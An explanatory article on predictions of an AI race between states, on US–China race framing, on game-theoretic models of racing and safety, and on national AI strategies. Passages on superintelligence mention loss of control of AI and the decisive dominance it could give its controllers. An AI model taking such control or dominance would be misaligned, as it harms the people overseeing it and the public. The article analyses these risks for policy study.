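# The Predicted AI Race Between States and the Rise of the US–China Race Framing

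## What did early writers on AI risk predict about competition between states?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and technology of machines that process information in sophisticated ways, such as recognising faces, translating text or driving a car. Politicians, executives and journalists often describe its development as a race between countries, especially the United States and China. In 2018 and 2019, when many governments were publishing their first national plans for AI, a small group of researchers warned that the technology could push states into a dangerous competition that none of them wanted. Their predictions were less definite than one might expect.

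Two more terms recur in the debate. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Much of the worry about a race concerned AGI, because whoever built it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

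### Risk without misuse or accident

In 2019, most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the use of AI to do harm, such as spreading a faked video of a politician. Accidents happen when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Remco Zwetsloot, a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe, director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, objected that year in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes. They wanted analysts to look further back, at how a technology changes the incentives people face. Risk that arises this way is called structural risk, and it can exist even if nobody misuses the technology and it works as intended.

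Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example was the railways of Europe in 1914. The timetables interlocked so tightly that leaders had to decide quickly and mobilise their armies either completely or not at all. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, this pressure helped to turn largely defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains worked and nobody had misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways contributed, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged, so the case illustrates the idea but does not prove it.

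The two authors described how AI and its surroundings influence each other. AI can change the situation that decision-makers face. For example, a state can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its missiles and submarines would survive a first strike to hit back. By improving data collection and analysis, AI might let a rival find those weapons. A government that feared this could feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself, and the fighting that followed need not involve any AI weapons.

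Existing pressures also shape how people build and use AI. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

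Legislatures, regulators and courts can change such incentives for every company in a country at once, but no authority has that power over states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, on autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without waiting for a human decision. Work knew that such weapons carry serious accident risks, and he thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and left it at "an operational disadvantage because they're operating at machine speed". An official can sincerely hold that view and still order weapons he considers unsafe. If officials on the other side reason the same way, the result is what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less secure, so the other responds in kind.

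The article does not forecast a race between the United States and China, or mention China at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe came closest when they asked, in a list of questions, whether AI might "make competition appear to be more of a winner-take-all situation". They gave no dates or probabilities, and they warned that the effects of technological change are very hard to predict. They described early 2019 as a time of "relative calm and stability". They also pointed to rivals who had cooperated over dangerous technologies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the treaty that limited their missile defences. They argued that competition can produce harm that nobody intends, and that states can often escape it only by acting together.

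### From incentives to a race

In his research agenda *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) called it "plausible" that an international race would emerge if people expected advanced AI to bring strategic military or economic benefits. He defined a technology race by the large gains from being ahead of others, as opposed to simply having the technology. Competitors then have strong incentives to give up other things they value, such as safety, transparency or democracy, for a better chance of leading. Safety is especially at risk because it probably requires a great deal of caution before anyone deploys a powerful system, and caution takes time.

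Dafoe also asked what might set off a race. One precedent was Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. US intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower's administration did not want a space race, so it tried to persuade Americans that the satellite was not a significant development. But within months, public alarm had redirected US technology policy.

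In the agenda, Dafoe also asked how a leader might keep its lead, for example by closing off research or assets such as compute, and when governments might securitise AI. Officials and others securitise an issue when they get it accepted as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures.

One argument in the agenda is in tension with its warning about races. Dafoe suggested that a race may be more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, though he asked whether that conclusion was robust. If it is, and if a race is likely anyway, leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. A reader who accepted all of Dafoe's warnings about racing could therefore conclude that the leading state should hold its rivals back. The rivals might well see that as hostile and speed up, which would intensify the race.

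His view of cooperation was mixed. He listed six conditions that would make an agreement on advanced AI more likely, and thought that AI compared badly with other fields on four of them:

- The parties need to agree on what compliance would consist of.
- They need to be able to check it easily, publicly and quickly.
- A party that keeps its word must not face much danger if another cheats.
- The incentives to cheat must otherwise be low.

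He was more hopeful about the remaining two conditions. Governments might come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to humanity's survival, which would give them a strong common interest. He also wrote that China and the West had a relatively cooperative relationship compared with the parties to other international arms races. He made that judgement in August 2018, in a document that also mentions President Trump's trade war with China. This condition depends least on AI, because if relations worsened for other reasons, an agreement on AI would become harder to reach even if the technology hadn't changed.

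Writers of the time also disagreed about who would be racing. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, forecast that an AI arms race was coming but was unlikely to be a two-way contest between the United States and China. It predicted that many countries, and some armed groups, would compete in many separate races, because AI is software with uses across the whole economy. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, left open whether two countries would dominate, since that depended on how quickly others could catch up with a leader. If private companies drove progress, military uses might spread quickly and the first country to develop them would gain little. If armies found commercial AI hard to adapt, existing powers such as China and the United States could gain much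 more from moving first.

### Talk of a race

Other warnings concerned race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of this framing as well as those of an actual race. They saw some basis for the framing, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and states were setting ambitious goals. China's government, for example, had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about corner-cutting on safety and governance and about a higher risk of conflict, and they looked for other ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration.

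Hagendorff argued in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) that talk of a race can do harm even where no race exists, because a race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". Such talk can also help to start a race. A government that speeds up because it believes a rival is racing may give that rival a real reason to respond, even if the belief is false. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that "beliefs matter" to how a race for AGI might emerge. If AGI began to seem imminent, people might conclude that there was no room for many winners. He listed rhetoric first among the things that people could work on immediately.

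Zwetsloot had raised this concern about the United States and China three months before the article on structural risk. In *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (2018), Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding counted fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" from before 2016, and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. This crude measure shows only that people were using the phrase. They mainly criticized a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, which in their view exaggerated China's strengths and so risked feeding the zero-sum thinking that Lee himself warned against. As an example, they noted that a Chinese semiconductor fund, which other analysts had cited as a $150 billion sign of strength, had invested only $12 billion since 2014. A return to a Cold War mindset, they wrote, could lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early.

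The worry was still current in June 2026, when a project at Cambridge University published a collection of essays on AI and geopolitics. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors warned that race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

The two views imply different remedies. If incentives are the main cause, more careful language will do little, and states need agreements they can verify. If the framing creates much of the pressure, the people who spread it bear more responsibility, and a different description of the same facts could have led to different policies. Incentives and framing could also both be driving the race.

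### AI race and arms race

Writers often use "AI race" and "AI arms race" interchangeably, but an arms race is specifically a reciprocal build-up of weapons. In an AI race, two or more parties speed up AI development because each fears falling behind. The parties can be companies or states, and most of what they build may be civilian. Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) that competition across all sectors of several economies is not really an arms race, and that calling it one is potentially dangerous.

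Most scholars now take a similar view. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to reject the "arms race" label for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI has so many uses, but accept that an arms race in military AI could be part of it. Dafoe, in a 2022 handbook chapter titled *AI Governance*, called the word "arms" largely off-point. He observed that most of the geopolitical activity concerned supply chains, industry, scientific capability and prestige.

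The definition of an AI race is narrower than the term's everyday meaning. A government that spends heavily on AI for economic growth is not racing. There is also no race if only one side is worried about the other.

### What would count as evidence

None of these authors drew up a checklist, but their arguments imply signs that one can look for:

- National strategies and official speeches cite a rival's progress as a reason to go faster.
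- Governments try to hold rivals back, for instance by denying them compute, as well as to advance themselves.
- One government's measures draw reciprocal responses. The second government should either point to the first one's action or change course soon after it.
- Officials or companies give up safety for speed and have a foreign rival in mind when they do. This is hard to establish, since a company that opposes regulation may talk about a rival and be thinking about its profits.
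- Attempts at cooperation fail even though both sides say they want safety. Failure means little by itself, because states fail to agree about many things. It fits the prediction better if they could not verify compliance or feared that the other side would cheat.

The most important sign of a race is each country responding to what the other does, because two countries could also invest in the same technology for their own reasons. Even if every sign appeared, the cause of the race would still be uncertain.

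Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that changing one agent's behaviour would leave a structural risk about the same. They compared such a risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, defines structural risks in much the same way, as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that a change to just one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented. Applying this test to the AI race means asking whether the United States and China would have ended up in roughly the same place if a particular president, adviser or company had acted differently.

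The test has limits. Nobody can rerun history, so the best substitutes are events such as a change of government, which can show whether a policy survives. The test also suits people and companies better than countries, because another person or company can often take the place of one that drops out, whereas if either the United States or China dropped out, the race between them would end by definition. The answer will usually be a matter of degree. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a co-author, describes structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, and warns against treating it as a separate category.

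An older rivalry makes the test harder to interpret. If Washington and Beijing already distrusted each other, that distrust was one of the conditions under which people developed AI, and it would also have remained if any one official had been removed. A race that passed the test could therefore still result more from that history than from anything special about AI.

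## How could governments that want safety end up racing?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the security dilemma to explain how officials can order weapons they consider unsafe. The political scientist John Herz named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. He argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, none can feel entirely secure, so each keeps gathering power in response to the others, even if none of them wants conquest.

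### When the dilemma is strong

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states do not fight almost constantly, as this account alone would lead one to expect. He answered that the dilemma varies in strength, and he examined what strengthens or weakens it.

Governments can never be sure of each other's intentions. Even if a rival is peaceful today, its leaders cannot bind their successors. Governments also tend to assume that their own good intentions are obvious. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that only an aggressor had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. He said any country that felt threatened should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty could only be a sign of guilt. A government that thinks this way will keep arming and take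 each of its rival's responses as proof of hostility.

It also matters whether a state can defend itself without acquiring the means to attack. A state can do this with forts, which cannot be used to invade. But Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and whatever its ministers intended, that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other and get some warning when a neighbour prepares to attack.

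Jervis's other main condition was the offence–defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If defence has the advantage, each side can offset the other's latest build-up with a smaller one, so the competition dies down. If offence has the advantage, each side must respond quickly and may do best to strike first.

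Mistaken beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can be enough to make states less secure. Before 1914, European leaders thought that offence had a large advantage, but trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Jervis argued that if they had understood the weapons they already had, even Germany, with powerful enemies on both sides, could have made itself secure by building strong defences, and nobody would have gained by mobilising first.

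He called a world "doubly dangerous" if offence has the advantage and nobody can tell it from defence. He thought most periods of history were less dangerous because defence had the advantage, even though the two still looked alike.

The security dilemma explains conflict between states that would be content with what they have, but not the behaviour of a state that wants to dominate others. Confusing the two kinds of state can be disastrous. British leaders in the 1930s, influenced by their view of how the First World War had begun, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Whether China or the United States seeks dominance through AI therefore has to be judged from evidence rather than from the theory.

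### How well AI fits

Governments are uncertain about each other's AI capabilities as well as each other's intentions. They can count a rival's planes and missiles, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is hard to count and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead, and in a crisis both might expect to win a war.

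The part of Jervis's account that best fits AI is the difficulty of telling defence from offence. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them or an attacker exploit them, and nobody can tell from the model itself which use its developers intend. A model is also easier to hide than a missile silo, a point that critics of nuclear comparisons make in the literature Hatz reviewed.

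The offence–defence balance is much less clear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI may shift it in unpredictable ways, because work on defences can also improve the means of attack. The report cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. For cyberattacks, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offence–defence balance" to mean several things, including relative spending, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of an attack. It treats asking which way AI is moving the balance as more useful than reaching a single verdict.

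The stakes are highest for nuclear weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that AI could help a rival find hidden missiles and submarines. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks even a superhuman AI would struggle against countermeasures. AI could therefore belong in either Jervis's doubly dangerous world or the milder one. Jervis observed that states usually calculate conservatively, so many may plan for the dangerous one.

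### A two-state example

A small example shows how much depends on trust. Suppose two governments, A and B, each decide whether to restrain AI development or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each government.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

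Both governments like mutual restraint best. Suppose A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*. If A restrains, it gets 4 when B restrains and 0 when B races, an average of 4*p*. If A races, it gets 3 when B restrains and 2 when B races, an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, so *p* must be greater than 2/3. A government that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome should therefore still race unless it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to restrain.

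Race talk can lower A's confidence that B will show restraint. If A puts the chance of B's restraint at 75%, restraint is worth 3 to A and racing is worth 2.75. If speeches about an AI race bring A's estimate down to 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. A now races, even though the payoffs haven't changed.

B may hear the same speeches, and it may also notice that A has become suspicious. Jervis described this spiral using Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. A hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them fear that he will leave. They then become more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave too. Game theorists call games with this structure stag hunts or trust dilemmas.

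Officials can also overlook mutual restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither would build, and Jervis noted that this omission strongly biased the analysis. Race framing can have a similar effect, because people who assume that somebody will win a race are unlikely to ask whether the race is necessary.

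Now suppose that a government which races alone gets 5 instead of 3.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A's estimate of what B will do no longer matters, so talk that changes only this estimate makes no difference. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have had 4 each if both had held back.

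Whether incentives or rhetoric caused the race is disputed, and the answer depends partly on which game governments are playing. Reassurance can prevent a race in a stag hunt, and alarm can start one, but preventing a race in a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, for example by agreeing on penalties for racing. The distinction is less clear in practice because governments act on the payoffs they believe in, so rhetoric can change the game. An adviser who persuades a president that the winner will take everything may raise a payoff from 3 to 5 in the president's mind.

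Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can also make restraint possible. Suppose each government restrains until the other races, and from then on always races. A government that races first gains one point in that round, getting 5 instead of 4, but loses two points in every later round. On average, racing first brings no gain as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three. This only works if each government can see what the other is doing and if there are later rounds. There might be no later rounds if a technology let its first owner dominate everyone else.

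### "Racing to the Precipice"

Real developers do not face a simple choice between racing and restraint, because they can give up a little safety or a lot. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, built a model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has five main ingredients:

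- **Capability.** Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- **Safety.** Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.
- **Enmity.** A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
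- **The number of teams,** *n*.
- **Information.** Teams may know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing its safety level alone. The calculation is simplest if nobody knows anything about capability. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But lowering *s* also adds some risk of disaster in the one case in *n* in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With five teams, full enmity and a μ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

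For a μ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and here fewer teams do too, with one exception. If skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If skill hardly matters (μ is close to zero), the teams take almost no precautions.

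Surprisingly, information about capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about capability chooses its safety level for an average contest. If it learns that it is weak, it has more reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.3 to be sure that even a rival that takes no precautions can only tie. The chance of disaster is then 70%. A leader a full point ahead could be completely safe.

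A later model of races between states qualifies this finding. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that races are usually more dangerous if a small lead makes victory much more likely. But in their model, information about rivals could raise or lower the risk, depending partly on what states learned. States that discover they are far apart compete less, so intelligence about a rival's AI programme could calm a government as well as alarm it.

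Armstrong and colleagues kept their model simple and acknowledged several omissions. In the model, all teams feel the same enmity towards each other, no team has partial or unreliable information, and the race has no stages in which teams can react to events. The model also leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Someone always builds the AI, so the model cannot show when everyone would agree to stop.

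In the versions with information, the most capable team always wins, so a weaker team never overtakes it by taking more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied the possibility of such overtaking in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, a state that is behind usually waits to catch up before using a risky technology if it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. A capable and very hostile state may cut corners while it is still behind. According to Hatz's summary, better safety research can also backfire by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

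### The case for racing

A state's incentive to race depends on how much it would lose if its rival won. Some people expect the loss to be enormous because the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, an idea Bostrom explored at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument usually concerns artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost every intellectual task.

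If the first country to build superintelligence could disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, nobody could deter it, and any state that had held back would depend on its goodwill from then on. Holding back would not keep a state safe from accidents either, since a rival that lost control of its superintelligence would endanger everyone. A government that believed all this could think it prudent to race despite a considerable risk of disaster.

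Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes both men as examples of this reasoning.

Americans had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of a crash programme said if the Russians built one first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Their opponents thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead. Both countries had the bomb within a few years, and neither gained lasting dominance from it. This precedent is a reason to doubt that being first brings a decisive advantage, but it doesn't rule one out for AI, which might improve much faster once it can do AI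 research.

According to Katzke and Futerman, AI would give the leading country a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. The country's military power would have to jump very suddenly, because rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene in time, and the new system would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as the steam engine and electricity did, the country that led its development might gain no such advantage. Spies could also shorten a country's lead by stealing the finished model.

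### The reply in "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of Oxford University, assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that both assumptions count against racing, for three reasons.

The first risk is war. If a US project threatened to make Chinese and Russian nuclear weapons useless, those countries would have strong reasons to attack its data centres and chip factories before it succeeded. The United States could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand what was happening, if it kept the project secret, or if they thought they could still win. Rivals that did not understand would not be racing, so the United States would not need to race them. Such a large project is unlikely to stay secret.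 Rivals that still hope to win must be close behind, so the United States would lack the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety.

The second is loss of control. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Loss of control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop and test new safety methods. The argument does not depend on any particular estimate of how hard AI is to control.

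Finally, they warn that a company or group of officials in the winning country that controlled such a system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other citizens as over foreign states. This could end democracy in the United States, even if Americans had raced to protect it from China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, as in the first table above. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. Their reasoning requires that if only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, although their table reverses these two figures. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other state restrains itself is greater than one in nine. A system for checking compliance could be far from perfect and still provide enough trust.

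In a less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with its survival would go ahead. On these figures, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too. How much trust a government needs to hold back therefore depends heavily on what it thinks it would lose by racing, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

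Agreements to limit AI would also be hard to verify. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing military secrets. This is hardest when a technology is used throughout the economy and its civilian and military uses look much the same. Katzke and Futerman concede that an agreement covering all AI would probably fail for this reason. They are more hopeful about an agreement on superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They add that developers could escape detection if they learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less compute. Satellite images also cannot show whether a company is training a commercial model or something more dangerous, and the company itself might not know how capable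 the result will be.

Their argument works best against people who share both of its assumptions. A president who expects a decisive advantage but thinks AI will be easy to control would be less persuaded. It also barely covers governments that want better AI for their economies and ordinary weapons, a goal that was closer to mainstream US policy when they wrote. Rendall and colleagues also question the war scenario, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would then be unlikely to attack a nuclear power to prevent it.

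In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) suggest that which of the two games states are playing depends on how much they fear a catastrophe compared with a rival's victory. In their model, two states can each pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they fear a rival's victory more, especially when they are almost level. Between these extremes, under some conditions, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Under others, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it, so an agreement that suits one side may not suit the other.

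Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to the beliefs of the few officials in Washington and Beijing who would decide.

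## Did governments adopt the language of a race?

National strategies show more directly than polls how officials describe AI. A strategy that names a rival or promises victory is evidence of race framing. It is weaker evidence of racing, because a government can promise to lead the world without spending anything. Budgets and rules require more commitment, so they are better evidence of racing. *Narratives of Tech Wars* (Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann, 2023) adds that governments write about AI partly to win support at home and partly to signal their intentions abroad.

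Silence is also hard to interpret, because officials may avoid naming a rival in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes people who held background conversations with President Biden's senior officials and described the officials as "unusually blunt in private" about wanting to stop China from getting ahead in AI.

### China's plan of 2017

Canada published what most people regard as the first national AI strategy in 2017. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July that year. Creemers, Webster and colleagues published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks.

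The Council wrote that AI had "become a new focus of international competition". It said "the world's major developed countries" were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security and hurrying to publish plans. It concluded that China had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" and build a "first-mover advantage". The Council thus gave other countries' efforts as a reason for China to move faster, which is one of the signs of a race. But in its assessment of the strategic situation, it named no rival and did not call the competition a race.

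The Council also presented China as a country that was catching up. It counted China second in the world for published papers and patents, but admitted a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It then set goals in three steps:

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep up with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
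| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become "the world's primary AI innovation center" | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

China could reach the industry targets no matter how well the United States did. But the 2030 goal was to be the world's primary centre, which only one country can be, so foreign readers understandably took it as a challenge.

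Most of the Council's other reasons for developing AI were domestic. It called AI a "new engine of economic development" and hoped it would help with an ageing population, environmental limits and public services. It also wanted AI to detect changes in public psychology early to help maintain social stability. It wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results, and it promised to minimise the risks of AI and to have the first laws, ethical norms and safety assessments in place by 2025.

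The plan also came out during a commercial boom in AI. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) describes flashy conferences, self-driving car projects at seemingly every mid-sized technology company, and advertisements on the Shanghai metro for English lessons taught by AI. Officials who wanted to support a fashionable industry would have had reason to write an ambitious plan even without a foreign rival.

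Lambach and his co-authors looked for the same themes in 15 Chinese policy documents from several ministries, the State Council, standards bodies and government think tanks. They recorded how each document described the world, the United States and the European Union (EU), and China's own aims. They also counted indirect references, such as "competitors", when the context made clear who was meant.

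Lambach and colleagues found almost no direct mention of the United States or the EU in the Chinese documents, apart from lists of American and European policies on topics such as standards and ethics. The documents mostly portrayed AI as a technology for the economy and society, and competition as economic. Some of the wording was still forceful. A 2018 white paper on technical standards referred to guaranteeing that China's AI industry would "seize the lead and gain the advantage in global competition". In 2021 the Foreign Ministry urged countries not to seek "absolute military advantage", which the researchers read as a reference to the United States.

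The project was meant to compare China with the United States and the EU, but these first results cover only China, and the researchers chose the documents for their relevance. In July 2023, they called the "AI arms race" a misnomer and thought it very unlikely that the three powers' rhetoric would lead them into a security dilemma, partly because official language about AI seemed to them to have become more down-to-earth. Over the next two years, American officials' language moved in the opposite direction.

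### How American wording hardened

US defence officials were using the phrase "arms race" by 2018, though cautiously at first. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2021), quotes Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defence, who said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it". He was calling for more investment at the time. In 2020 Will Roper, the head of Air Force procurement, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition".

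The language spread beyond the armed forces. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives often referred to hostility and competition between countries. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that race rhetoric went from "a sporadic talking point to an increasingly institutionalized position".

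In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to examine how trade with China affects national security. The proposal, which invoked the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, was the first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commissioners placed it among the ten most important of their 32 recommendations, and all 12 voted for the report.

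The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. They asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give parts of the AI industry a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill rated orders first. The programme would therefore have relied on private companies far more than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests.

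This was the clearest call for a race up to that point in the official US documents discussed here, but the Commission can only advise. According to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*, the Commission offered no specific funding plans. The commissioners also described the Chinese threat less specifically than the remedy. In the introduction to their executive summary, they listed AI with chips, aviation, batteries and robotics as industries in which China seeks dominance, and did not mention a Chinese AGI project. However, one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, pointed to rapid Chinese progress towards AGI when he discussed the report.

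Eight months later the president's own staff adopted the language. The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025 (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). The plan has "Winning the Race" on its cover, and its opening line describes America as racing for "global dominance" in AI. Its three signatories compared this race to the space race, called it "imperative" that America and its allies win, and described their plan as a "roadmap to victory". President Trump, quoted at the front, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

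The plan's introduction mentions "competitors" but does not name China. Later, the plan includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies and directs a government testing centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. On the plan's web page, the White House contrasted America's stagnant energy capacity with the rapid growth of China's electricity grid. Ford described the policy as an effort to stay ahead in "the race with China".

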